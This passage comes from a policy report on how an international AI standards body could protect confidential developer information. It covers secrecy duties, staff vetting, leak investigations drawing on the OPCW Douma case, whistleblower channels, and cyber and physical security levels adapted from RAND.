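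IAEA staff also have a duty of confidentiality that applies whether or not they sign a nondisclosure agreement. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the agency's safeguards rules from the 1960s, which forbid staff to disclose commercial or industrial secrets, or any other confidential information they learn through safeguards work. These rules are binding to the extent that an agreement between the agency and a state incorporates them. The agency's founding statute contains a similar prohibition.

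Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is broader than either inspectorate's rules. It applies to the European Commission, national authorities, the private bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. All of them must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as national security interests and the conduct of investigations.

| Duty | Who has it | When it ends | Who may receive or release the information |
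|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW secrecy agreement | Each staff member, including consultants | Five years after employment | Persons authorised under the OPCW's rules |
| OPCW treaty duty | The Director-General, inspectors and other staff | No end date | Persons authorised under the OPCW's rules |
| IAEA safeguards duty | Agency staff | No end date in the rules | The Director General and staff whom he or she authorises |
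| Article 78 of the AI Act | Everyone involved in applying the Act | No end date in the article | Authorities, which may still exchange information and issue warnings |

A statutory duty of confidentiality covers people who never signed an agreement, and developers cannot negotiate special terms. The EU can write such a duty into law, but an international body would need its member states to agree on the duty in a treaty and then enact it in domestic law. Until they did, the body would have to rely on contracts and its own staff rules.

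### Agreements in the AI industry

Leading developers already share some safety information with one another under contract. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to do so. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories that the agreement covers: vulnerabilities, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards; threats, such as groups that try to gain access to models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

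A standards body would want all three. The agreement shows that competitors will put such sharing in writing, but it is weaker evidence that they would share as freely with an international body. Forum members both give and receive information, so a firm that leaks can expect the others to stop sharing. A standards body would mostly receive information, but it could give developers a similar reason to contribute by sending them warnings drawn from everyone's reports.

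Outside evaluators already work under nondisclosure agreements, and Charnock and colleagues propose fuller terms for those who work inside a developer. Evaluators would use company-managed devices and take away few or no copies. The developer could redact sensitive details from a report, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues warn that if the developer controls the evaluators' notes too tightly, outsiders may reasonably doubt that the review is independent.

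### Vetting without a security service

A nondisclosure agreement works on people who intend to keep it or fear the consequences of breaking it. Vetting is meant to identify everyone else before they get access. A government can have its security service examine an applicant's finances, travel and contacts, and compare them with intelligence files. An international secretariat has no such service. It can verify degrees, call referees and search public records, but it has to ask governments for anything more. Governments would vary widely in how carefully they checked their nationals, and one that wanted to place a spy in the secretariat would willingly vouch for that person.

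The OPCW's rules rely heavily on what staff report about themselves. It can require employees to supply facts from before their appointment that bear on their suitability. Employees must report any arrest or criminal charge other than a minor traffic violation, and they must promptly inform the Director-General if a government or anyone else outside the organization tries to make them act disloyally. Such reports can help an honest employee under pressure, but a recruited agent will not make one.

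States can help vet staff when their own secrets are at stake. They must consent to each inspector the IAEA designates, partly to protect industrial secrets, as Charnock and colleagues note. A similar rule would let the home government of a leading developer run its own checks on proposed assessors, but it would also let that government exclude the most demanding assessors or everyone from a rival country. The standards body could reduce this risk by letting a state object to an assessor's access to its developers' files, but not to the assessor's employment.

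Governments also lend staff to international organisations such as the IAEA, which takes on experts whose governments cover the cost. A frontier AI body would probably need many such people, because developers pay more than it could. A specialist on loan from a national AI institute may arrive with a security clearance, but will usually return to an employer that decides their next promotion. OPCW staff swear not to take instructions from any government. A standards body could ask for the same oath and still keep borrowed staff away from the files of their home country's competitors.

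Even a good check produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that two in 1,000 applicants are foreign agents, and that vetting flags 80 per cent of agents and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 52 people, of whom one or two would be agents. A standards body therefore shouldn't reject every applicant who raises a doubt, particularly if the doubt is mainly about nationality. It could investigate further, or hire the person for work that requires no secret files.

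An applicant with a false identity can win a place at an international body. In April 2022 the Netherlands refused entry to a man who was due to start an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Dutch intelligence service, AIVD (2022), said he was Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, using the identity of a Brazilian, Viktor Muller Ferreira. The court was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine. The internship would have given him access to its building and systems, and a chance to recruit sources.

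American prosecutors later charged Cherkasov with acting as an agent of a foreign power and with visa and bank fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Fraudulently Obtained Entry to the United States Using Brazilian Alias*. These are allegations, and Cherkasov admits he is Russian but denies being a spy, according to Teletica's *El falso brasileño que quiso infiltrarse en Corte Penal Internacional*. His five-year prison sentence in Brazil was for using false documents. A Brazilian judge has since ordered his deportation, according to Eckel's *Brazil Orders Russian Man Who Spent Years As 'Deep-Cover' Agent in US*.

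The International Criminal Court had already accepted a Russian spy as an intern, the head of the Dutch intelligence service (AIVD) said in DutchNews' *Dutch uncover Russian spy, trying to work for the International Criminal Court* (2022). The AIVD, rather than the court, stopped him. Ordinary recruitment checks are poorly suited to such applicants because recruiters look for degrees, work experience and professional memberships. Agents like him acquire these to make a false identity more convincing, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing. The AIVD says such a cover identity generally takes years to build.

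A standards body would therefore depend on the security service of its host country. That service would have its own interest in the body's files, especially if the country had a leading AI developer. The body could ask the service for warnings about applicants without giving it any say over which files they see.

The case is also a reason to vet people by their access rather than their rank. An OPCW internship notice includes work on the organization's filing system and confidentiality regime, including helping to enforce need-to-know. An intern in such a post might see no secret documents but could still learn where they are and who handles them.

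### Knowledge that people carry away

An assessor who has seen three developers' safeguards knows which approach worked best and, even under a nondisclosure agreement, will find it hard to forget this when advising a fourth. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently transfer such knowledge. Some commercial agreements therefore allow the recipient to use whatever its staff retain in unaided memory. Developers would be unwise to agree to such a clause with a standards body.

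Cooling-off periods reduce the risk by delaying the next job. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised, and senior auditors face a similar restriction on taking top financial posts at a client. These rules are meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer, whereas a developer worried about leaks wants to keep assessors from joining its competitors. If both restrictions applied, an assessor who had reviewed most of the leading developers would have almost no developers left to join.

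A delay helps more when the knowledge ages quickly. If know-how loses half its commercial value every six months, a quarter of that value remains after a one-year ban. If it takes two years to lose half, about 71 per cent remains. A body could set longer periods for people who had seen slowly ageing material, but it would struggle to recruit unless it paid them while they waited. The bans may also be difficult to enforce, because California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, generally treats contracts that bar people from joining a competitor as void.

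Developers' own employees can often move straight to a competitor. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under sufficiently strong restrictions could in some respects pose less risk to a developer's intellectual property than its own staff do. This is plausible when an evaluator works with a single developer, but an international assessor might learn the secrets of several.

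The body could give each developer its own assessment team, as law firms do when two clients have competing interests. Each team would know only one developer's secrets, so nobody could carry ideas from one developer's review into another's. With six developers and three specialists for each, the body would need 18 people, whereas a shared team might need only six or eight. There may not be enough qualified people, and someone would still have to see all the teams' files to compare them.

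Separation conflicts with rotation, another common safeguard. Inspectors who stay with one company for years may become too friendly with it, and Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews. But an assessor who moves from one developer to its rival brings the first developer's know-how. The body could instead assign people to work on test methods or general standards for a year or so after a review, before they assess another developer. They would keep using their expertise while the details they remembered went out of date.

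### Warnings about danger

A promise of secrecy can also stop people from reporting a danger. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from voicing concerns, except to the companies that might be failing to address them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated.

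OpenAI replied that employees could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by members of its board. Both channels are inside the company, so they don't answer the complaint that employees couldn't take their concerns outside it. OpenAI also made the fair point that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors.

The employees proposed that companies neither make nor enforce agreements that prohibit criticising them over risks. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Once this channel existed, they would use it before going public. An international standards body could be the independent organisation. In that role, it would receive information that developers' employees had promised to keep secret, and national law would have to protect those employees from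 being sued for sending it.

The body's own staff would also need a way to raise concerns. Under both the OPCW's staff regulations and the IAEA's safeguards rules, the organisation's Director General decides whether to authorise disclosure. Neither provision gives an alternative to an inspector who believes that the Director General is suppressing a finding. A dispute of this kind led to the leak of OPCW documents about an attack in Douma, Syria.

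An exception for safety concerns could let staff report a danger without disclosing everything they know about it. An assessor might be allowed to say that a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent and that its developer had told the public otherwise, but never to release the instructions. The assessor would first go to an officer who did not report to the head of the body. If nothing happened within, say, 30 days, the assessor would go to a small panel named by the member states, and only after that to the public. An immediate danger would need a much shorter deadline.

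Developers may object that a disgruntled employee could abuse such an exception, and some would share less because of it. A narrow list of facts that may be disclosed would reduce that risk. But Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements preserve whistleblowing rights, and note that strict requirements to notify the developer first could delay a disclosure or discourage people from speaking up at all.

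Another proposal is a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against evaluators for good-faith work within agreed limits. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for one in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). An evaluator protected from lawsuits could still lose the developer's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings even when no contract forbids them.

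A standards body with a treaty right of access would be less exposed to this pressure than one that relied on invitations. A body that relies on invitations should be especially careful with exit clauses, which Charnock and colleagues mention as a way for developers to withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to join a trial. But in a system meant to check compliance, it would let a developer block an unfavorable report by leaving, so the body should at least keep the right to announce that the developer had left.

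## Investigating and punishing breaches

People are more likely to keep a promise of secrecy if they expect someone to enforce it. The OPCW has a detailed procedure for enforcing such promises, which it used after documents about a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, began to appear online in 2019. The case shows how much an international body can do on its own authority, and how a sanction can fail years after the body imposes it.

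### From allegation to finding

The OPCW policy defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, whatever the intention or the consequences, so an official who sends a file to the wrong address has committed one. The policy also covers staff who ignore the handling rules and create a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing is disclosed.

If a member state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. The state should make the allegation in writing and, if it can, identify the information, the time and place, and the damage. Even without an allegation, the Director-General must act on a "sufficient indication", meaning that specific facts support a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred. As soon as he decides to investigate, he sends written notice to the states and staff involved. A standards body would be wise to copy the relevant computer records before sending this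 notice, because it gives a guilty person time to delete messages.

The investigation starts with a preliminary review to establish whether there is a prima facie case, meaning evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to conclude that a violation had occurred. This threshold is low because reviewers do not yet have to decide whether the evidence is true. A log showing that an assessor had e-mailed a developer's test results to a private account would meet it, even if the assessor later gave an innocent explanation.

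Once there is a prima facie case against a serving official, the Director-General can, as an interim measure, remove the official from certain duties, withdraw their access to information, stop their pay or, in a serious case, suspend them. Withdrawing access limits the damage, but stopping someone's pay before a finding is closer to punishment and could give a person in debt a reason to sell what they know.

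Investigators may interview staff, examine documents and ask states how they handled the information. Staff must cooperate, but investigators may not coerce anyone. If the inquiry lasts more than three months, the Director-General sends a progress report to those entitled to the full findings, except the suspects. If a vulnerability leaked from an AI standards body, the body would need to warn the developer within hours to limit the harm, before it knew who was to blame.

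The final report comes in two versions. The full version is classified and goes to those directly involved, including the accused and any state that complained. The shorter version leaves out confidential material and irrelevant private details, and any member state may ask for it. These restrictions keep the inquiry from spreading the secret further, but readers of the shorter version cannot check the evidence for a finding of guilt. To assess how serious the breach was, the report has to consider whether it was deliberate, negligent or accidental, what damage it did, and whether anyone gained from it. If there was no breach, the report should say so and exonerate the accused.

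### Discipline, immunity and the courts

Serving staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) face discipline under the staff rules and can appeal. Most of those penalties do not apply to former staff, who have no job to lose. The Director-General can still censure former staff in writing, bar them from working for the OPCW again, or take away financial entitlements such as those in the staff provident fund, all without first consulting the disciplinary committee. These penalties would do little to deter a former official who has withdrawn their savings and does not want to return.

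Criminal prosecution is possible only if the organisation waives immunity, which protects international officials from national courts for their official acts. Immunity exists partly to stop a government from prosecuting an inspector whose findings it dislikes. Former staff may keep it for what they did in office. The Director-General considers a waiver only if the breach was serious and caused damage, and the organisation has established who was responsible. The official may be able to appeal against the waiver.

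Requiring proof of damage before waiving immunity would work poorly for AI secrets. A hazardous transcript may circulate for years before anyone misuses it, and a developer may never be able to prove that a rival's progress came from a stolen training method. A standards body should be able to waive immunity when a leak has created a serious risk of harm.

After a waiver, a government still has to prosecute. The policy calls on member states to take legal action, but each state determines whether its own law applies. A state's official secrets law may cover only its own secrets. A trade secrets law might cover an assessor who sells a training method but not one who publishes a dangerous transcript out of conviction. Some states have legislated for the chemical inspectorate. For example, Australia's act implementing the convention has a section on secrecy (Australian Government, 1994). If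 the leaker has moved to a country outside the convention, the Director-General can only ask the member states for authority to consult that country's government and encourage it to act.

A government that leaks information faces mainly political consequences. It has to explain how it handled the information and take appropriate legal action. The Director-General may also raise the matter with the Executive Council, the smaller group of states that oversees the secretariat. The breach procedure does not provide for a fine or an automatic loss of access.

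In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly read from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). He said the report mentioned traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and he suggested that BZ rather than a Novichok nerve agent had poisoned them. To correct this misleading leak, the OPCW had to reveal more about its methods by explaining that the BZ belonged to a control sample used to check the laboratory's work.

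### Who pays, and who settles disputes

The OPCW is exempt from liability for its staff's breaches, so an injured company has little recourse. If an inspector sold the company's process to a competitor, the company could try to sue the inspector, but only after a waiver of immunity. An Australian company would probably have no better chance suing its own government, because the same 1994 act has a section headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization etc."

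The states that drafted the OPCW's rules knew about this gap. Before the convention took effect, a group within the OPCW's Preparatory Commission had to address compensation for losses and the use of national courts against leakers. It recorded that it had received no further proposals on either. The current policy leaves both to national law or to separate agreements between the organisation and particular states.

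Disputes can go to the Confidentiality Commission. States nominate its 20 members, but the members serve in a personal capacity. The Commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation, disputes that the full conference of member states refers to it, and disputes that two states agree to bring.

The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) sets out the procedure. The complaining side describes the breach, the damage and the remedy it wants, and the other side has 30 days to respond. The commission then offers mediation. If that fails, it can hold a hearing to establish the facts or, with both sides' consent, appoint five of its members to seek a settlement. Its final report states whether a breach occurred, who was responsible and how much damage it caused, and recommends a remedy. The parties pay the costs, and they can ignore the recommendation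 unless they have agreed to binding arbitration.

A company cannot start a case. It can only ask its government to do so, although the commission may let it make submissions if it has a substantial interest in the outcome. An AI developer under the same rule would depend on its government, which might have reasons to avoid a dispute with the standards body at the time. However, the commission's power to require the Director-General to open an investigation or extend an earlier one is worth copying, since the Director-General may be reluctant to investigate.

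### The Douma leaks

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, on the outskirts of Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria, concluded on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible. A different OPCW team later blamed a Syrian air force helicopter.

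In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics and activists who disputed the official account, published an internal OPCW document about two gas cylinders found at the scene. Its author, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson, judged it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. According to Al-Bab, a blog that is highly critical of the inspectors, the OPCW suspended Henderson two days later, shortly before his contract was due to end.

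More disclosures followed in October, when Brendan Whelan, a former inspector who had written most of the first draft report on Douma, presented his evidence to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks published ten documents from late November.

By then the Director-General, Fernando Arias, had opened an inquiry. According to SABC News, he told member states that he had acted after further evidence appeared that someone had shared the document with people not permitted to see it. Arias's deputy told member states in his OPCW (2020) briefing that he had led the inquiry with two investigators from outside, so the Daily Herald (2020) was only partly right to call it independent and external.

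The inquiry ran from July 2019 to February 2020. The investigators interviewed 29 people and examined e-mails and other electronic evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson and Whelan "Inspector A" and "Inspector B", though their names were already well known.

Henderson was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission but had helped it in Syria. In July 2018, without permission, he approached companies about a study of the cylinders, and the team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders. He then engaged university professors, telling them that the organisation was officially employing them. A forensic examination found Highly Protected material on a USB drive he had given them. He also exchanged drafts with the professors through his personal Gmail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who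 had no need to know.

Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018, but the investigators found that he kept discussing Highly Protected information about Douma with members of the secretariat, some of whom had no need to know it. The OPCW concluded that both men had committed "deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality", which it considered serious. It had opened the inquiry because the website published Henderson's assessment. After seven months, it did not have enough evidence to find that either man had given the website the assessment, and it could not identify who had.

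The OPCW censured both men in 2020 and barred Whelan from working there again. It does not appear to have waived either man's immunity, and no state appears to have prosecuted them.

The inspectors and their supporters see the case as punishment for scientific dissent. Whelan (2026) writes that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He says it also omitted that levels of certain chlorinated chemicals at the scene were no higher than expected in nature. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 and then tried to arrange a meeting. In June he received a letter that, he says, addressed none of his concerns but reminded him of his secrecy agreement. Arias's chief of cabinet later told two staff members that the instructions were "to not engage with this person". The Courage Foundation, which organised the Brussels meeting,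 complained that the OPCW's only public reply to the inspectors' concerns was to accuse them of breaching confidentiality.

Arias replied that the two men were not whistleblowers, but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". According to the OPCW, the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months after the two men had stopped working on it, and consulted three independent experts on the cylinders. Whelan had also confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report. According to the blog Al-Bab, the OPCW told Henderson to pass his assessment to the team responsible for identifying the attackers, because it bore on who was to blame. The blog adds that the final report addressed most of the material from Whelan's draft that had allegedly been suppressed.

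The later evidence may resolve the scientific complaint, but it does not explain why a former inspector with a specific concern spent three months trying to get a reply. Even a justified complaint would not have entitled either man to give secret files to people who weren't cleared to see them. An investigation of the leak could settle only the question of disclosure, and the scientific question would have needed a separate scientific review. Governments soon joined the argument. In April 2020 the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW sent the secretariat written questions about its briefing on the breaches (*Note Verbal*, 2020).

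Whelan challenged his punishment at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal ruled in his favour in late 2025. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a programme sympathetic to Whelan, reports that it set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the organisation had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. He had originally sought €350,000.

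The ruling establishes that the OPCW mishandled the discipline, but the tribunal did not decide what happened in Douma. Whelan argues that the OPCW's submissions to the tribunal confirmed that managers had withheld evidence and shunned dissenting inspectors, but this is his interpretation. The same tribunal has overturned other organisations' penalties, including the European Patent Office's dismissal of two staff union leaders, as Kluwer Patent Blog reported. A standards body should therefore give an accused person the precise charge and the evidence for it, even when the evidence is secret. If necessary, it could show the files to a lawyer with security clearance.

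### What a leaker can expect

How much the threat of prosecution deters a leaker depends on several uncertain steps. Somebody has to notice the leak, trace it to a person, waive that person's immunity and secure a conviction. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, then:

expected penalty = detection × attribution × waiver × conviction × sentence

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances are 80, 30, 50 and 50 per cent, and the sentence is five years. The chance that a leaker goes to prison is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6 per cent, and the expected penalty is 3.6 months. The table shows what happens if the body makes one step certain and leaves the others unchanged.

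| Step | Invented probability | Expected penalty if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80 per cent | 4.5 months |
| Attribution | 30 per cent | 12 months |
| Waiver of immunity | 50 per cent | 7.2 months |
| Conviction | 50 per cent | 7.2 months |

Attribution matters most in this example because, as the least likely step, it has the most room to improve. Doubling the chance of attribution to 60 per cent would raise the expected penalty to 7.2 months, as would doubling the sentence to ten years. Better attribution would also protect innocent colleagues from suspicion. A body can improve it with short access lists, reliable records, and small differences in wording between copies, so that investigators can trace a leaked copy to its reader. By contrast, professors and at least seven colleagues had handled Henderson's assessment before it appeared online.

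The step that matters most may depend on the leaker. If a spy flies home to the government that recruited them, they have almost no chance of being convicted, so the expected penalty is close to zero however reliably investigators can identify them. The same is true of any leaker if the head of the organisation never waives immunity.

Serving staff also risk dismissal, which requires neither a waiver nor a court. With the same numbers, their chance of being caught and identified is 24 per cent. If losing the job would cost an official €200,000, the risk of dismissal adds an expected loss of €48,000. Former officials can't be dismissed, which is a reason to make the criminal law cover people after they leave.

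The calculation assumes that leakers weigh the likely punishment against the benefits of leaking. People who leak by mistake don't, and people who leak on principle may accept the punishment. Henderson told OPCW officials that he was surprised the document had got out but happy that his information was finally public. The threat of a longer sentence might not have changed his mind, and if his complaint had been right, deterring it would have been bad.

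### What an AI standards body could add

The body's founding treaty could require every member to make it a crime for present and former staff, contractors and government delegates to disclose its confidential material without authority. The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which covers civil nuclear work in Europe, already requires member states to treat similar disclosures as offences under their own secrecy laws and to prosecute on request. An AI treaty could also require a state to extradite any suspect it will not prosecute. The offence should cover only deliberate or reckless disclosure, and the staff rules should deal with ordinary mistakes.

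A government could use a broad offence to punish an honest assessor. Immunity would be the main protection, so the head of the organisation should not decide alone whether to waive it, because they may be embarrassed by the leak or under pressure from a large member. An independent panel could waive immunity when there was strong evidence of a serious breach, and refuse when the prosecution looked like retaliation. National courts would need to hear some evidence in private, since a public trial could spread the secret further.

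Even if its treaty gave it immunity from lawsuits, the body could accept liability by contract and agree to settle disputes through binding arbitration. The loss from a leaked training method is hard to measure, so the contract could fix a payment for each kind of material, up to a limit. If, again with invented numbers, the limit were €100 million and the chance of a full payout were 2 per cent a year, the expected cost would be €2 million a year. Member states could cover this through a common fund or insurance.

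Compensating developers for leaks from the body would give member states a financial reason to fund good security and give developers more confidence in handing over files. But most of the files would also exist on the developer's network. A developer that had to prove the leak came from the body would seldom be paid, but without that requirement the body could end up paying for leaks from the developer's own staff. The contract could let arbitrators divide the loss when both had held the file and neither could show that the leak came from the other.

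If a government is responsible for a breach, the body could suspend that government's access to confidential files but let it keep its seat and its vote on standards. An independent panel should decide, because governments on the council might protect an ally or punish a rival. If the panel had good evidence, it could suspend access to the most sensitive files while it investigated. It could restore access once the government had fixed the weakness or disciplined those responsible. A powerful member could retaliate by telling its developers to stop cooperating, so the threat of suspension would work best against states that need the body's information more than the body needs theirs.

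The Douma case suggests how the protected channel for reporting wrongdoing should work. At the OPCW, consulting colleagues about secret material counted as a breach if they had no need to know it, so the people who receive reports should already have clearance to see the relevant files. Former staff should have the same access to the channel, since Whelan had left the organisation before the report he objected to came out. Whoever receives a scientific objection should have to answer it in writing by a deadline, and both the objection and the answer should be kept with the assessment for later reviewers to read.

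The channel also needs authority over the managers it may criticise. Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization official, worked on a report about Italy's response to Covid-19 that the WHO withdrew less than 24 hours after it appeared online. He said he was then demoted and isolated. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, the WHO's appeal board thought he was most likely entitled to protection as a whistleblower, but he was not recognised as one in two internal proceedings or, later, by the ILO tribunal. A standards body could make its panel's findings on retaliation binding, and require managers who penalise a whistleblower to prove that they did so for a reason other than the disclosure.

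Such a channel might not have prevented the Douma leaks. Henderson had somewhere to send his assessment, though not where he wanted, and some people will reject any answer that goes against them. But if the body had examined the complaint promptly and independently, it could much more easily defend its finding and any sanction for a later leak.

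## Cyber and physical security

An outsider who breaks into a standards body has signed no secrecy agreement and has no job there to lose, so the body has to rely on the design of its computer systems and premises to stop them. This design also limits what a dishonest employee can take.

The IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), a draft guide for governments, treats information security as the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Information has integrity if it is accurate and complete, and it is available if authorised people can use it when they need it. These aims can conflict. For example, locking a vulnerability report in a vault keeps it confidential but may prevent the duty officer from reading it on a Sunday. The guide recommends a graded approach, in which information gets stronger protection if its compromise would have more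 serious consequences.

### The main controls

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no link to the internet or to any office system connected to it, so a remote attacker has no direct connection to it. Staff carry files across on removable drives, which can also carry malware. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached the isolated control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB drive. A standards body can reduce this risk by scanning every drive on a separate machine. It can also install a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, so that files can enter the isolated network but cannot leave by the same route.

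Encryption protects files on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transmission, as long as the attacker doesn't also have the key. The body should therefore store its keys separately from the files, in tamper-resistant hardware that can use a key without revealing it, and require two officers to approve each use of a key. Once an authorised reader opens a file, encryption no longer protects it from malware on that reader's computer, which can copy whatever is on the screen.

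Attackers often steal passwords with fake login pages. Hardware-backed login protects against this by requiring the employee to plug in a small device, which holds a secret that never leaves it and responds only to the genuine site. Attackers may then pose to the help desk as an official who has lost the device, so the body should issue replacements only in person.

Logs show who opened which file and how far an intruder got. An intruder with an administrator's powers will try to delete them, so the body should send copies to a machine that accepts new entries but no deletions. It should also divide the administrator's powers so that one person runs the servers, another controls the keys and a third looks after the logs. Then no administrator acting alone, and no attacker who has stolen one administrator's login, can take a file and erase the evidence. With a deputy for each role, this takes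 six people.

Other controls apply to the room where people read the files. Staff leave their phones outside, because a phone can photograph a page, and an attacker who controls it remotely can listen through its microphone. A vestibule with two doors that open one at a time stops anyone from following an authorised person in. Shielding in the walls blocks faint signals from electronic equipment, which a skilled eavesdropper nearby can turn back into data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on these signals except for classified facilities. A standards body that rented space in an ordinary certified data centre would probably not get this protection.

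The last control is legal. In a host-state agreement, the country where an international organisation has its headquarters promises not to enter the premises or search the archives without the organisation's consent. The OPCW has such an agreement with the Netherlands. These agreements protect against a search warrant, or a government that wants to see a competitor's file, but not against a secret cable tap. They bind only the host, so a body that stored files on rented servers in another country would need protection under that country's law too.

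### RAND's attackers and levels

How many of these controls a body needs depends on who is attacking it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they could put into one operation. It describes five security levels, each meant to stop the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
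|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but more access | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
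| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The most capable states can mount more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year, so a standards body wouldn't have to be especially important to face one.

Each level includes the controls of those below it. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight, because a state attacker may know of flaws that nobody else has found. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, four layers would reduce the chance of success to about 6 per cent and eight to 0.4 per cent. But if several layers used the same software, one flaw could let an attacker through all of them.

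The levels are expert judgements based on interviews with 32 specialists, who disagreed most about the top two. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND claims only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations.

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible with the technology then available. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that engineers could use proven technologies to build level 5 facilities for running finished models, but users would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so engineers still need to confirm its conclusion by building and testing a facility.

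Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft of requirements for whole organisations. The Task Force is a non-profit that wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. In their design, model weights stay inside a single building on a network with no outside connections, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the part that holds the weights. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to copy. A 100-kilobyte inspection report would take less than a second, so a standards body would gain much less from a speed limit than a developer would.

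The US government has also begun working on standards. Its standards institute, NIST, held a workshop in July with an agenda that lists talks on a RAND level 3 standard and on the task force's draft (NIST, 2026). In August NIST released a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

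Developers themselves seem to be well below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that in December 2026 the Financial Times cited two unnamed people who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, gave the same assessment on the record. In August, Anthropic had acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

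### What each kind of material would need

RAND's original security levels were for model weights, which a standards body should refuse to hold. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. This version is closer to a standards body's problem, because know-how also sits in documents, e-mails and people's heads. It lists 44 ways to steal such information. Experts judged several of them feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so a standards body would waste much of the money it spent on shielded rooms if it had not fixed its passwords first.

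The second security level consists mostly of standard good practice, such as encrypted devices and proper exit procedures. The third adds formal classification, separate network segments, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour, and a ban on personal devices and removable drives for sensitive work. The fourth isolates the sensitive network, requires two people to be present for access to the most sensitive material, and restricts staff travel and remote work. The fifth may require living quarters on site.

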